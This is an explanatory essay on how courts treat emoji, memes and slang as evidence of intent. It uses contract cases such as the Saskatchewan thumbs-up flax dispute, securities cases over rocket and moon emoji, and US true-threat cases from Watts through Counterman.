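# Emoji, memes and slang as evidence of intent, in court and for language models

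## What intent means, and what counts as an informal signal

Emoji, emoticons, memes and slang are informal signals, whose meaning comes from how a group uses them rather than from a fixed definition. Courts consider them as evidence because many legal questions depend on what a person meant or planned, and much of the evidence for that is now in text messages and social media posts. Lawyers have argued over such signals in cases about threats, contracts, drug sales, sexual harassment and stock fraud. Language models, the software behind chatbots, make similar judgments when they respond to what a user seems to want by writing a joke, a meme caption or a request in slang. Both courts and models have to infer intent, a word that covers several different things.

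### Four questions about one message

Suppose someone texts "see you tomorrow" and adds a pistol emoji. The words conventionally announce a meeting and the emoji shows a gun, though the kind of gun depends on the platform. According to the 99% Invisible podcast episode *Emoji Law*, Apple redrew its pistol as a water gun in 2016 and many other companies did the same, but X, formerly Twitter, has since gone back to a firearm.

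What a sender meant can differ from what a reasonable reader would understand, and from what the sender planned to do. A teenager might message a classmate about a water fight, using a gun emoji that his screen shows as a plastic toy. He means "get ready to be soaked". But if the classmate's screen shows a revolver, and the two boys quarrelled at school that morning, a reasonable reader could take the message as a threat. The sender may not have planned to do anything, and may even have already decided to stay at home.

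Different facts can produce other combinations of answers. A man who sends the same message to a former partner may mean to terrify her, and succeed, without planning to go near her. Another man may plan an attack and send the message as a private joke that nobody understands until afterwards. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the other three.

Speaker meaning is what a person intends to convey by a message, as opposed to what its words or symbols conventionally mean. The classic account is in the philosopher Paul Grice's 1957 article "Meaning". For Grice, a speaker means something by an utterance when he intends it to produce a response in an audience, intends the audience to recognise that intention, and intends this recognition to be part of what produces the response. To show why the recognition matters, Grice imagined leaving a man's handkerchief near the scene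 of a murder so that the detective will suspect the man. Even if the detective does, nobody has *told* him anything, because the trick works only if he misses the intention behind it.

A pistol emoji sent to frighten someone passes Grice's test. The sender wants to frighten the reader, wants her to recognize that intention, and relies on her recognizing it. But courts also use informal signals as evidence of facts the sender did not mean to reveal. Holbrook's *Emojis in Court*, a post for criminal lawyers in North Carolina, gives the example of *United States v. Jefferson* (2018). A federal appeals court affirmed the defendant's robbery convictions and counted among the evidence a Facebook post with a firearm emoji, which he had made after the robberies. The prosecution could use the post as evidence of what he had done, whatever he meant his Facebook friends to understand by it.

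### Whose understanding counts

Speaker meaning is hard for a court to establish because the sender is the best witness to it and often has the most reason to lie about it. Anthony Elonis, whom prosecutors charged with threatening his estranged wife on Facebook, had used an emoticon sticking its tongue out. He argued that it showed he was joking, but his wife took it as an insult, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Digital Emotions* (2015) recounts. The US Supreme Court reversed his conviction in 2015 without discussing the emoticon, so it did not decide whose reading should have counted.

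Courts deal with this gap using two kinds of test: an objective test, based on how a reasonable person would have understood the message, and a subjective test, based on what the sender actually knew, wanted or disregarded. Contract law mostly uses the objective test. Applying it, a Canadian court ordered a farmer to pay damages after he replied to a contract with a thumbs-up emoji, which he said only acknowledged receipt. Criminal law more often requires proof of the sender's state of mind as well, on the principle that punishment should depend on a guilty mind.

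Even under an objective test, a court must choose whose position the reasonable person is in. In *State v. DRC*, a teenager texted her friends about her mother, who later looked at the phone and was frightened. The appeals court asked what a reasonable person in the *speaker's* position would have foreseen, according to *Emojis Keep Teen Out of Jail*, a post by Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who has followed emoji cases for about a decade. A reasonable person in the mother's position, who had not been part of the friends' conversation, might have understood the texts differently.

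For subjective tests the question is how much the sender must have had in mind. American criminal law usually distinguishes four states of mind, which the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal laws, set out in 1962. Applied to the pistol message, with the harm being that the reader feels threatened, they are:

- **Purpose:** the sender wants the reader to feel threatened.
- **Knowledge:** the sender is practically certain that the reader will feel threatened, whether or not he wants it.
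- **Recklessness:** the sender is aware of a substantial risk that the reader will take the message as a threat, and sends it anyway.
- **Negligence:** the sender does not notice the risk, but a reasonable person would have.

Negligence differs from the other mental states in this list because it doesn't depend on what the sender was thinking, so it is in effect an objective test. If the boy whose screen showed a water gun never considered that his classmate might see a revolver, he acted without purpose, knowledge or recklessness, and he could be held liable only under a rule that punishes negligence. Since 2023, the Supreme Court has required at least recklessness for true threats, meaning serious expressions of intent to commit unlawful violence.

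None of the four, as applied here, depends on whether the sender planned to shoot anyone. A plan matters for other charges, such as conspiracy or attempt, and it matters a good deal to a police officer deciding whether to go to the sender's home that night.

### The signals and what they add

An emoticon is a face or attitude typed with ordinary keyboard characters, such as :-). An emoji is a small picture that computers handle as a character, like a letter. The word "emoji" joins the Japanese for "picture" and "character", and its resemblance to "emotion" is accidental. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the international standard for digital text, gives each emoji a name and a number, but each company draws its own version. The standard contained more than 3,600 emoji by September 2021, according to the American Bar Association's *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?*.

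An internet meme is an image, clip or phrase that people copy, alter and pass on, so that each new version relies on the reader's knowledge of earlier ones. Slang is informal vocabulary that a group uses with its own meanings. In the *State v. DRC* texts, for example, "bet" probably meant "for sure", a reading Goldman credits to his research assistant.

Emoticons mostly add tone. Emoji can add tone or carry content of their own, so Holbrook compares them to gestures. A shrug changes the force of the words that go with it, while a nod can be a complete answer. A pizza emoji is a complete answer to "what do you want for dinner?" A thumbs-up after "I had a great time today" instead affects how the reader takes those words. Adam Aleksic, a linguist interviewed by 99% Invisible, calls it a "tone tag" that an older writer may use to confirm the statement and a younger one to mark it as sarcastic.

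Memes work mainly through shared reference. Someone who does not know the original image or the joke attached to it may take the caption literally. Slang usually carries content and also shows that the writer belongs to the group that uses it. Emoji can do both. Sports fans use the goat for "greatest of all time", and a watermelon signals support for Palestine. Goldman (2023) explains in *Q&A About Emoji Law* that pimps use the crown to declare themselves king, and people outside sex trafficking may not know that the symbol has a criminal meaning. He also points out that every emoji can be associated with something illegal. This is a reason to be wary of lists of suspicious symbols, since a list that includes the crown will also flag many birthday messages.

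### Context, and room for denial

An emoji alone establishes little about intent because it can have so many functions. Holbrook imagines a young man who texts his girlfriend that he is willing to "pistol" her disapproving parents so they can be together. She replies with the emoji that Unicode names "folded hands". She may be begging him not to do it, praying that he will, or sending what she thinks is a high five. The reply could make her a conspirator or the one person who tried to stop him, and a prosecutor could not determine which from an emoji dictionary.

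Earlier messages, the relationship between the two people, and what happened next can all help show what a symbol meant. A federal court in Virginia considered an email between co-workers that contained a "Hitler emoji", which looks sinister out of context. The court read it in context and concluded that one colleague was jokingly calling the other a "meanie" and a taskmaster. Meaning also depends on place. Desmond Upton Patton, a professor of social policy at the University of Pennsylvania, told the ABA Journal's *Moons, Fire and Pigs* that a running man, a smiling devil and a gun may mean on the South Side of Chicago that someone is coming to get you, and something completely different in North Carolina.

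An emoji's meaning can be even more local, shared by only two people. In *U.S. v. Reed*, which a federal appeals court decided in December 2025, a suspected drug dealer named Swanagan had written on Facebook that he needed "sum" followed by a water-drops emoji. A federal drug officer, applying for a wiretap, swore that the drops stood for methamphetamine. Swanagan produced internet dictionary entries that gave them a sexual meaning. The court let the officer's reading stand on the narrow ground that a possible second meaning did not show that the officer had lied or been reckless about the truth. The ruling therefore concerns the officer's honesty more than what Swanagan meant. Goldman, in *Appeals Court Accepts That the "Water" Emoji Can Be Slang for Methamphetamine*, concludes more broadly that the law can properly recognise a slang meaning two people have developed between themselves,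 even if the public does not know it.

The sender and recipient of an emoji may see different pictures, a complication that spoken slang does not have. Most companies draw the pistol pointing left, but at least one draws it pointing right. If the pistol is placed between a crocodile and a police officer, the officer is shooting the crocodile on one phone and the crocodile is shooting the officer on another. Goldman therefore tells the judges he trains that emoji depictions should come into evidence at least in pairs, showing what the sender saw and what the recipient saw.

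A meaning that depends this much on context is also easy to disown. Grice later observed that a speaker can cancel what he has implied but not said by adding "but I don't mean that", without contradicting himself. Someone who sends "see you tomorrow" with a pistol emoji can say he was talking about paintball, which is much harder to claim after writing "I will shoot you tomorrow". Some people choose the vaguer form for this reason. Kirley and McMahon (2020) note that emoji can make casual messages clearer but also introduce deliberate ambiguity.

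Honest and dishonest explanations of a message can be identical, which makes it hard for a court to tell them apart. In *United States v. Ballenger* (2023), a case about the attack on the US Capitol, the defence argued that three messages had been sarcastic and that the versions in evidence had left out the emoji. A prosecutor asked Ballenger how she knew that the emoji marked a statement about storming the Capitol as unserious. She answered that she knew because the statement had not been serious. The court found no credible evidence of sarcasm. In a passage quoted in Goldman's *2023 Emoji Law Year-in-Review*, it added that a few sarcastic messages would not have undermined the many others that showed an intent to disrupt Congress that day. This second point is stronger because it did not require the court to decide what the missing emoji meant.

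### How often courts meet these signals

The best measure of how often the question comes up is a census of US court opinions that Goldman has kept since about 2016, with opinions dating back to 2004. He found at least 26 opinions from 2016, 166 from 2021 and 225 from 2023. The 2023 figure was up 17% on the year before and brought the total to 1,017. eDiscovery Today's *Cases Involving Emojis Are Still on the Rise* (2024) reports that 216 of the 225 opinions involved emoji and 9 involved emoticons. Goldman's latest annual review covers 2023, though the repository of Santa Clara Law, his law school, lists a 2025 version of the dataset.

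Goldman compiles the census from keyword alerts in Westlaw and Lexis, the two main databases of American case law, plus a few opinions he finds in other ways. An opinion counts if it uses the word "emoji" or "emoticon", so the total includes many cases in which nobody disputed what a symbol meant. Most of the opinions only mention a symbol while reciting the evidence, according to Goldman's *2021 Emoji Law Year-in-Review*. In one 2021 case, an emoji was very important for a reason unrelated to intent. The plaintiff said her evidence came from an iPhone 5, but it contained an emoji found only in software too new for that phone to run, and the court called the evidence a fabrication. The most common subjects that year were sexual predation, with 21 cases, and employment discrimination, with 19.

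The count also misses many references. In *Frequency of Courts' References to Emojis and Emoticons Over Time*, Goldman did not search for synonyms such as "smiley", which is also a surname and returns over 10,000 results. He also could not search for the pictures themselves. He found *Fry v. Robinson* only by chance, because the 2017 opinion prints three smileys and a wink but uses neither of his keywords. Many opinions never reach the databases, and much of what courts do, from plea bargains to jury verdicts, produces no opinion. Goldman calls the dataset a "directional indicator", not a precise count.

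Opinions that mention an emoji often don't display it, and fewer than one in ten of the 2021 opinions did. In *Dean v. REM Staffing*, the trial court described an email as reading "Yes, I accept. Dear" followed by a smiley, and held that it formed a settlement. The appeals court affirmed but quoted only "Yes, I accept", although Goldman thinks the omitted parts could have reversed the meaning. The census does not cover memes or slang, because Goldman's search keywords do not include terms for them.

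## When an emoji counts as agreement or as a promise of profit

The smiley in *Dean v. REM Staffing* was worth arguing about because a one-line email can bind its sender. Whether it does depends on assent, meaning conduct that a reasonable person would take as agreement to a contract. Contract law uses this objective test because each side has to plan around what the other appears to have promised. A grain buyer who thinks he has secured a crop may resell it right away. If the farmer could escape the contract by swearing that he had privately meant something else, he would have the most reason to do so after the price rose, when the buyer would have to pay more to replace the crop.

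A reservation someone keeps to himself therefore does not count. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man wrote on the back of a restaurant bill an agreement to sell his farm for $50,000. He later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because the buyer had taken it seriously and had good reason to. The result would have been different if the buyer had known about the joke, because the test is how a reasonable person would have understood the agreement in the other party's position, knowing what that party knew.

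### The flax contract

The best-known emoji contract began in March 2021, when Kent Mickleborough, a buyer for the grain company South West Terminal, texted farmers in Saskatchewan to offer C$17 a bushel for flax delivered that autumn. Chris Achter was one of those farmers. His father called Mickleborough, who then called Achter. Mickleborough later said that on that second call they had settled on 87 tonnes for November and Achter had promised to confirm the contract by text. Achter said that they had not discussed details, and that he was busy calving about 400 cows.

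After the call, Mickleborough drew up his company's standard contract, signed it in ink, and texted Achter a photo of the front page with the words "Please confirm flax contract". Achter replied with only a thumbs-up emoji. His flax crop failed, and in November he told the company that he was not bound because he had not signed. By the end of that month, flax was trading at C$41 a bushel, and the company sued his farm.

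The company had been buying grain from the farm since about 2012, and during the pandemic the two men began making contracts by text. Three times in 2020, Mickleborough sent a photograph of a signed contract for durum wheat and asked Achter to confirm its terms. Achter answered "Looks good", "Ok" and "Yup", and each time he delivered the wheat and the company paid him. They made another contract the same way in June 2021, three months after the flax exchange, when Achter again answered "Ok".

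In *South West Terminal Ltd. v Achter Land & Cattle Ltd* (2023), the Court of King's Bench for Saskatchewan relied heavily on these exchanges. Justice Keene reasoned that "Ok" could not have meant "I have received it", because Achter then delivered the wheat. The thumbs-up came at the same point in the same routine, so a bystander who knew the history would have understood it the same way.

Achter swore that the thumbs-up only acknowledged receipt and that he expected the full contract to follow by fax or email. He also expected it to include an "act of God" clause, which would excuse him if hail or drought ruined the crop. He said he always insisted on one when he sold grain he had yet to grow, but he admitted that he hadn't told Mickleborough he wanted one. The company's grain manager testified that contracts with the clause were rare. Between September 2021 and December 2022, the company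 made 10 of them and 1,187 ordinary contracts. Those figures date from after the flax deal, but they suggest that a buyer in Mickleborough's position had little reason to guess that Achter wanted the clause.

The company's lawyer also tried to establish what the thumbs-up emoji generally means. While cross-examining Achter by video, he searched Google for the emoji, found the meaning "I approve", and asked whether Achter agreed. Achter's lawyer objected that his client was "not an expert in emojis". Keene thought the company's lawyer should have asked what Achter himself understood by the emoji, but added that even Achter's answer would not have settled the case, because the test was what an informed bystander would understand.

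Keene disbelieved Achter's account and found that Achter had in fact approved the contract. The case is therefore a weaker test of the objective rule than its fame suggests, since on the judge's findings Achter meant yes and a reasonable reader would have understood him that way. A harder test would be a case in which the court believed the sender's claim that he had meant only "got it".

The damages were the difference between the contract price of C$669.26 a tonne and the end-of-November market price of C$1,614.09, multiplied by 87 tonnes. That came to C$82,200.21, and Keene added interest and costs.

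### Whether the emoji showed agreement

Achter's farm appealed, and in December 2024 the Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan dismissed the appeal by two votes to one in *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v South West Terminal Ltd* (2024). All three judges agreed that the parties had made a contract, but they disagreed about whether Achter had signed it.

On assent, the farm argued that a thumbs-up is inherently ambiguous. It quoted a Dictionary.com passage on the emoji's many uses, including sarcastic ones. Keene had quoted the same website for the meaning "assent, approval or encouragement". Chief Justice Leurer, writing for the majority, accepted that the emoji can merely acknowledge receipt, and said Keene would have erred if he had held that it always means "I agree". But a symbol can have a specific meaning in a given exchange even if it has no universal one. Leurer compared the emoji to an X,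 which can be a test of a pen, a mark of disagreement or a signature.

The farm also argued that no other emoji would have suited Achter better if he had wanted only to acknowledge receipt. Leurer answered that nothing had limited Achter to emoji, and that he had used words to form the earlier contracts. This answer is not strong, because a change from words to a picture could just as well signal a change of meaning. The message Achter was answering is better evidence for the majority's conclusion, since it asked him to "confirm" a contract in almost the same words as before. He also never contacted the company about the flax over the summer, apart from a brief discussion in September of a possible crop failure.

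Canadian appeal courts overturn a judge's finding of fact only for an obvious error that affected the result. The majority therefore held that Keene was entitled to read this thumbs-up as agreement. Another judge, with other evidence, could interpret a thumbs-up differently, and an appeal court could uphold that finding too.

### Whether it was a signature

The signature question arises because, under Saskatchewan's Sale of Goods Act, a court cannot enforce a sale worth C$50 or more unless the buyer has already paid something or accepted some of the goods, or there is a written note of the contract "signed by the party to be charged". The rule descends from England's Statute of Frauds of 1677. Ilg (2023) pointed out in *Thumbs Up, Bruh*, a comment on the University of Calgary law faculty's blog, that Keene had treated one emoji as both the acceptance and the signature.

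The majority looked to the purpose of a signature, which is to identify the signer and show that he approves the document. Over the centuries, courts have accepted crosses, initials, rubber stamps, printed letterheads and, on a will in 1935, a thumbprint. Achter's emoji conveyed his approval, and the data sent with it, including his phone number, identified him. It was enough that he intended to agree and knew that Mickleborough would see the message as coming from him, even if he did not know that the law would call this signing.

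Justice Barrington-Foote, dissenting, started from the ordinary meaning of "sign", which is to write your name or make a mark that stands for it, such as an X at the foot of a page. A thumbs-up only expresses agreement. He considered the emoji a "red herring" because the word "yes" would not have been a signature either. He also pointed out that every text message carries the sender's number. If that number plus any expression of agreement amounts to a signature, the court has in effect repealed the signature requirement for contracts made by text.

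He thought the requirement was still useful because it made people pause before they committed themselves. It was also easy to meet on a phone. Achter could have typed his name at the end of a message, used a signing app, or printed the page, signed it and sent it back. Achter left the signature space on the photographed form blank, and during the first wheat deal he had told Mickleborough that he could not work out how to sign on his new phone.

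In *Thumbs-Up Emoji Formed Binding Sales Contract in Canada*, Goldman finds the dissent odd, taking it to require that the emoji appear on the contract draft itself even though the two men had already chosen to do business by short texts. But Barrington-Foote accepted in his dissent that several texts can be read together and that a name typed in a message can be a signature. He also considered the earlier dealings good evidence that Achter had agreed, but not that he had *signed*, because it was equally unclear whether he had signed any of the earlier contracts.

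The majority replied, correctly, that a text counts as a signature only if the sender intends to be bound. But intending to be bound is already part of agreeing to a contract, so Barrington-Foote seems right that the signature rule now adds little in a text exchange. This worried the majority less because several provinces have abolished the rule without apparent harm, and Saskatchewan's law reform commission had proposed the same in July 2024. Goldman thinks American courts would have found the question easier because federal and state laws on electronic signatures would clearly cover such a reply.

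On 24 July 2025, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal in *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd* (2025) and ordered the farm to pay costs. The refusal leaves the majority's view of signatures as the law in Saskatchewan, though it does not endorse the lower court's reasoning. Courts in other provinces may choose whether to follow that view.

### If the facts had been different

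If the two men had never dealt with each other, a court would have only the disputed phone call, the request to confirm and the emoji. It could still find agreement, but Goldman thinks it might have been less confident. The contract's terms would also be harder to establish. Mickleborough had photographed only the front of a two-sided form, and the courts held that Achter knew what was on the back because he had seen it many times. A stranger would not have. Keene also reasoned, as a fallback, that the front page alone contained enough for a contract, but the majority declined to rule on that and Barrington-Foote called it a legal error. The majority also left open whether the emoji would have been a signature without the men's earlier dealings.

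If the parties had still been negotiating, a thumbs-up would more naturally have meant "I'll look at it". Courts found no contract in two comparable cases that didn't involve emoji. In *Druet v Girouard* (2012), a New Brunswick appeal court held that seven emails about a land sale could together satisfy the writing requirement, but that the parties had not intended to be bound. In *Can-Am Farms v Parkland Pulse Grain*, a 2004 Saskatchewan case, a grain buyer was still waiting to hear back from the seller and nothing had been settled. Keene distinguished that case because Achter's emoji answered a definite offer.

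The wording of the request matters as much as the stage of the talks. If Mickleborough had written "Did the contract come through?", the same emoji would have meant only that the contract had arrived. And if Achter had stated his reservation by adding "as long as there's an act of God clause", he would have been proposing different terms, and the company would have had to accept them before there was a contract.

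The farm's lawyer warned that the courts would soon have to interpret fist and handshake emojis, and Keene answered that they would have to be ready. On the majority's reasoning, a handshake in reply to "Please confirm flax contract" would probably count as agreement, and so might a fist bump between people who used it to agree. A crying-with-laughter face probably would not, because a reasonable buyer would want to ask what it meant. Some people read a thumbs-up as cold or sarcastic, but a court would ask whether a buyer in Mickleborough's position would have read it that way.

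### An apartment in Israel and a dispute in New York

The lawyers in the flax case looked for precedents as far away as Israel and New York. Keene compared the search to looking for a Rosetta Stone, and set the foreign cases aside because their facts and context differed. Two rulings from those places show how much the result can depend on the legal claim and the stage of the case.

In *Dahan v Shacharoff*, a 2017 case in an Israeli small claims court, a couple answered an advertisement for a rental home by texting the landlord that they wanted it and only needed to discuss the details. They added emoji that included a smiley, dancers, a comet, a squirrel and a champagne bottle. The landlord took down the advertisement, and the couple later stopped answering him. The judge held that the message was not a binding contract but still awarded the landlord 8,000 shekels, then a little over US$2,000,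 because Israeli law requires people to negotiate in good faith. The judge found that the cheerful symbols had encouraged the landlord to rely on the couple's interest, and that later smileys had misled him when the couple already had serious doubts.

Under the reasoning in the flax case, there would also have been no contract in *Dahan*, because the couple had said openly that there were details to settle. The landlord would then probably have lost in most common-law systems, including Canada's, because they recognise no general duty to negotiate in good faith. The squirrel emoji got much of the press attention, but it seems to have added little to the words "we want the house".

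*Lightstone RE v Zinntex*, a 2022 ruling by a New York trial court, is closer to the flax case because it also concerned a thumbs-up in reply to a proposed agreement, in a dispute over protective equipment. The court refused to give judgment without a trial because the parties disagreed about whether the emoji meant acceptance, which the judge regarded as a question of fact. Achter's lawyers cited the case to show that a thumbs-up is ambiguous, but the court decided only that the question needed a trial. That does not conflict with the Saskatchewan ruling, in which Keene answered the question on fuller evidence. Both sides had agreed that he could decide without a trial, and he had several completed wheat contracts to compare with the flax exchange.

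### Rockets and money bags

A text to one grain buyer has one intended reader, and a court can reconstruct that reader's history with the sender. Companies and investors also use emoji in public posts, and thousands of strangers may invest their savings because of them. Under US securities law, which regulates the sale of investments, courts consider how a reasonable buyer or investor would have understood such a post.

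*Friel v Dapper Labs* concerned NBA Top Shot "Moments", video clips of basketball plays that Dapper Labs sold as digital collectibles. Buyers sued, arguing that the clips were securities that the company should have registered. Under a test that the US Supreme Court set in 1946, a purchase can count as a security if, among other things, the promoter leads buyers to expect profits from other people's efforts. Dapper had posted tweets about recent sales of Moments that did not contain the word "profit" but did include emoji of rockets, rising charts and money bags.

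In February 2023 a federal judge in New York held that those symbols "objectively mean one thing: a financial return on investment", a sentence Goldman highlighted in his review of that year's cases. That is too broad as a general statement, because a rocket can also mean speed or excitement, and a money bag can stand for an expensive dinner. Saskatchewan's appeal court said it would have been an error to give a thumbs-up one fixed meaning. The New York judge's reading is easier to defend if it is limited to these tweets, which put the emoji beside sale prices. The emoji also served only as evidence of what Dapper had encouraged buyers to expect, and the buyers did not have to show that anyone at the company had lied.

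The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which requires a judge to assume that the facts in the complaint are true and decide whether they would support a valid claim. He let the case continue but called his conclusion narrow and said that not every such collectible would be a security. Dapper agreed in 2024 to settle for $4 million, so the question of how buyers had read the tweets never went to trial.

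### The moon over Bed Bath & Beyond

The second case is about a single emoji and an accusation of fraud. Ryan Cohen, an investor with a large online following, bought nearly a tenth of the struggling retailer Bed Bath & Beyond in 2022. That August its shares were rising fast although the company had released no good news. They had become a "meme stock", one whose price depends largely on enthusiasm in online communities. On 12 August the broadcaster CNBC published a sceptical article about the price, with a picture of a woman pushing a full shopping cart. Cohen retweeted it with the words "At least her cart is full" and a smiling moon emoji.

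Cohen sold all his shares on 16 and 17 August, and Business Insider put his profit at $68 million. By 23 August the shares were trading at less than a third of their peak, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Bratya SPRL v. Bed Bath & Beyond Corporation*. Investors sued, accusing him of talking up the price so that he could sell.

Among meme-stock investors the moon recalls the phrase "to the moon", a prediction that a share will soar and a call to buy it, though most readers would see it as decoration on a joke about shopping. Judge Trevor McFadden read the tweet from those investors' position, much as the Saskatchewan courts had read the thumbs-up from Mickleborough's position. In July 2023 McFadden's court dismissed one claim against Cohen and allowed the rest to proceed, in *In re Bed Bath & Beyond Corporation Securities Litigation* (2023). eDiscovery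 Today's *Moon Emoji Tweet is Actionable Rules Court* (2023) quotes the judge's finding of a "substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important".

This too was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the judge decided only that the investors' reading was plausible. To win on their main fraud claim, the investors would also have to prove Cohen's state of mind, usually that he meant to deceive investors or was reckless about misleading them. In *A Single Emoji Could Constitute Securities Fraud*, Goldman expected their lawyers to ask Cohen under oath why he chose the moon emoji. He thought they might also want an expert witness on how meme-stock investors use the phrase, though he did not expect the meaning to be hard to prove.

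The investors then wanted to sue as a group, which meant showing that all of them had relied on what Cohen said. If a share trades in an efficient market, where the price quickly reflects public information, courts normally presume that a public falsehood affected the price and that everyone who bought at that price relied on the falsehood. In September 2024 McFadden refused to apply the presumption or to let the group proceed. The shares had been in a short squeeze, in which people who had bet on a fall had to buy shares to limit their losses, which drove the price even higher. He accepted an expert's opinion that the tweet had not artificially raised the price, and that the later collapse looked like the end of the squeeze.

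Law360's *Si v. Bed Bath & Beyond Corporation et al* reports that McFadden confirmed this decision in March 2025. In the same order he repeated that the moon emoji is meaningful to meme-stock investors and can be "a rallying cry". The investors could no longer sue as a group, but their argument about what the emoji could mean still stood. Each of them would now have to prove that he had relied on the tweet, which could cost a small shareholder more than the shares had. *In re Bed Bath & Beyond Corporation Securities Litigation*, a page by Cohen Milstein, one of the investors' law firms, lists the case as current. None of these rulings decided what Cohen himself meant by the emoji.

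## Threat or joke: emoji and the speaker's state of mind

In the contract and securities cases, judges mostly needed to decide only how a reasonable reader would have understood the emoji. In a criminal threat case, an American court must also consider what the sender knew about how others would read the message. A laughing face or "jk" ("just kidding") may show readers that the words are a joke, and it may also be evidence that the sender expected them to read the words that way.

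### From *Watts* to *Counterman*

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a great deal of violent talk, but not true threats. The Supreme Court began to draw the line in *Watts v. United States* (1969). *United States v. Burger* (2026), a decision by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts the facts. A young man protesting against the Vietnam War told a small crowd that if the army ever forced a gun on him, he would aim it first at President Lyndon Johnson. The Supreme Court called this "political hyperbole". He had said it during a political debate, he had made it conditional on joining an army he vowed never to join, and he and the crowd had both laughed. People now often use an emoji in place of a laugh, but the sender's emoji doesn't show how the audience took the remark, as the crowd's laughter did.

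In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the Court added that a speaker can make a true threat without intending to carry it out, because the law also protects people from the fear a threat causes. Lower courts then disagreed about whether prosecutors had to prove anything about the speaker's state of mind.

Anthony Elonis's case gave the Court a chance to answer. His Facebook posts, written as rap lyrics, described wanting his wife's "head on a stick", shooting up a kindergarten class and killing an FBI agent, according to Drexel University's *Elonis v. United States*. The trial judge told the jury to ask how a reasonable person would interpret the posts. In his petition to the Supreme Court, Elonis cited his tongue-out emoticon several times. According to the law firm Morrison & Foerster's *Mixed Messages* (2016), he used it to argue that he had lacked the intent a crime requires, and that readers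 misunderstand such posts too easily for the law to punish them.

The Court reversed the conviction by eight votes to one in June 2015, because the judge's instruction had required only negligence. It was interpreting the federal threat statute, not the First Amendment, and it left open whether recklessness would be enough. A lower court then held that the faulty instruction had made no difference, so Elonis remained convicted. Popehat's *True Threats And American Cultural Gulfs* reports that he later received 151 months in prison for new threats.

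The constitutional question returned to the Supreme Court in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a local singer he had never met, opening a new account each time she blocked him. Some were hostile ("You're not being good for human relations. Die."), and others suggested he was watching her. She stopped walking alone and cancelled some performances. A Colorado jury convicted him under a purely objective test. The Supreme Court set the conviction aside because the state had not been required to show that he was at all aware that his messages could be read as threats.

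Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treats the meaning of a message and the sender's state of mind as separate questions. Whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, so "I am going to kill you for showing up late" is normally not one. If the statement is a threat, the state must also prove that the sender was at least reckless. Kagan reasoned that people who fear a court will misread them may otherwise censor things they have every right to say. She accepted that some people who send frightening messages will escape punishment because nobody can prove what they were thinking. The majority did not require purpose or knowledge, which would let more of them escape and, in its view, protect little extra speech.

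A court now has to answer two questions, which the Fifth Circuit set out in *Burger*:

- **The message:** would a reasonable person interpret it as a serious expression of intent to cause harm?
- **The sender:** was he aware that others could regard it as threatening violence, and did he send it anyway?

The prosecution must show that the answer to both questions is yes. It does not have to prove that the sender wanted to frighten anyone, so "I was joking" is not a complete defence. A person can be joking and still know that the reader may not realise it. After *Counterman*, Elonis's argument that readers easily misunderstand such posts would be risky, because someone who knows that and posts anyway nearly meets the definition of reckless.

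Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that the state must prove something about the sender's state of mind, but she would not have approved recklessness as the standard for all threat cases. In her concurrence, which FindLaw reproduces, she worried about a high school student, still learning what is acceptable, who sends a classmate violent lyrics or repeats language from an online forum. A student who never notices the risk is not reckless, so her worry is more convincing as a prediction about jurors, who may assume that the student must have noticed the risk because the message alarms them. She pointed out that norms for angry exaggeration vary greatly between communities, and that jurors bring their own norms to a case.

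### When a playful symbol did not help

*In re L.F.* (2015) is the clearest example of a court rejecting laughing emoji as a defence. L.F., a student at Fairfield High School in California, tweeted over several hours about shooting people there. One tweet began "If I get a gun it's fact I'm spraying" and included five laughing faces. *When Can Defendants Defeat A Criminal Threat Prosecution*, a post on Goldman's blog, reproduces tweets with more than two dozen laughing faces in total. L.F. also used "jk" and "Lmao". A parent called the police, and the principal sent a mass text and told a teacher named in the tweets to stay in the office.

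L.F. argued that the symbols showed she was joking. The California statute required proof that she specifically intended people to take her words as a threat, which is harder to prove than recklessness, but the appeals court upheld the finding against her. The court cited her named target, her statement that she was going to get a gun, and her threat to shoot anyone who called the FBI. She had also corrected herself about which wing of the school she would attack. Her account was public and had about 500 followers, and some fellow students replied to her posts. Coble's *Social Media Threats* reports that she received probation.

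The appeals court asked only whether the juvenile court could reasonably have reached its conclusion, so it might also have upheld a judge who believed L.F. Some of her followers had responded to the tweets as a joke, which was some evidence for her account. The blog post notes that one or two people took the tweets as threats and that nobody established whether their reaction was typical. Goldman adds that a post its own community finds hilarious can disturb outsiders. That is a good reason to be cautious in interpreting the laughing faces, but it does less to explain the correction from one wing to another.

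In *Enjaian v. Schlissel*, also from 2015, a law student in Michigan sued the police and a female classmate after they had him investigated, partly over his text messages. In one he wrote that he wanted to do "just enough to make [her] feel crappy", and added an emoticon that the judge described as a wide open-mouth smile. The judge dismissed the suit, finding that the texts showed he may have had an intent to harass and that the emoticon "does not materially alter the meaning". This seems right, because a smile after a stated wish to upset someone fits enjoyment at least as well as joking. But the judge found only that he may have had the intent, and a criminal conviction would need much stronger proof.

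### When it did

In *State v. DRC* (2020), a Washington appeals court reversed the conviction of a teenager who had used similar symbols. A juvenile court had found her guilty of threatening her mother in texts to two friends, Joshua and Lexy. Joshua had answered "lol", and she had then sent the "rolling on the floor laughing" emoji. The appeals court reasoned that even if Joshua had been worried until then, the emoji should have reassured him. In an older conversation with Lexy, jokes about murder came with emoji and "LMFAO". The court took this as an "unmistakable message of sarcasm" and as evidence that the girl habitually exaggerated with her friends.

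The court may have been generous. Goldman observes that an emoji that reverses the meaning of a text normally comes at the end, but in the more recent exchange with Lexy the laughing face came before the line about killing her mother. The court also did not discuss a message in which Lexy wrote "u really scare me sometimes !!" and the girl answered "I scare hella people". That exchange was easy to overlook under the objective test the court was using. After *Counterman*, a prosecutor would make it central evidence that the girl knew how her texts affected people. It would still be weak evidence, since Lexy could be scared of her friend's sense of humour without thinking that the mother was in danger.

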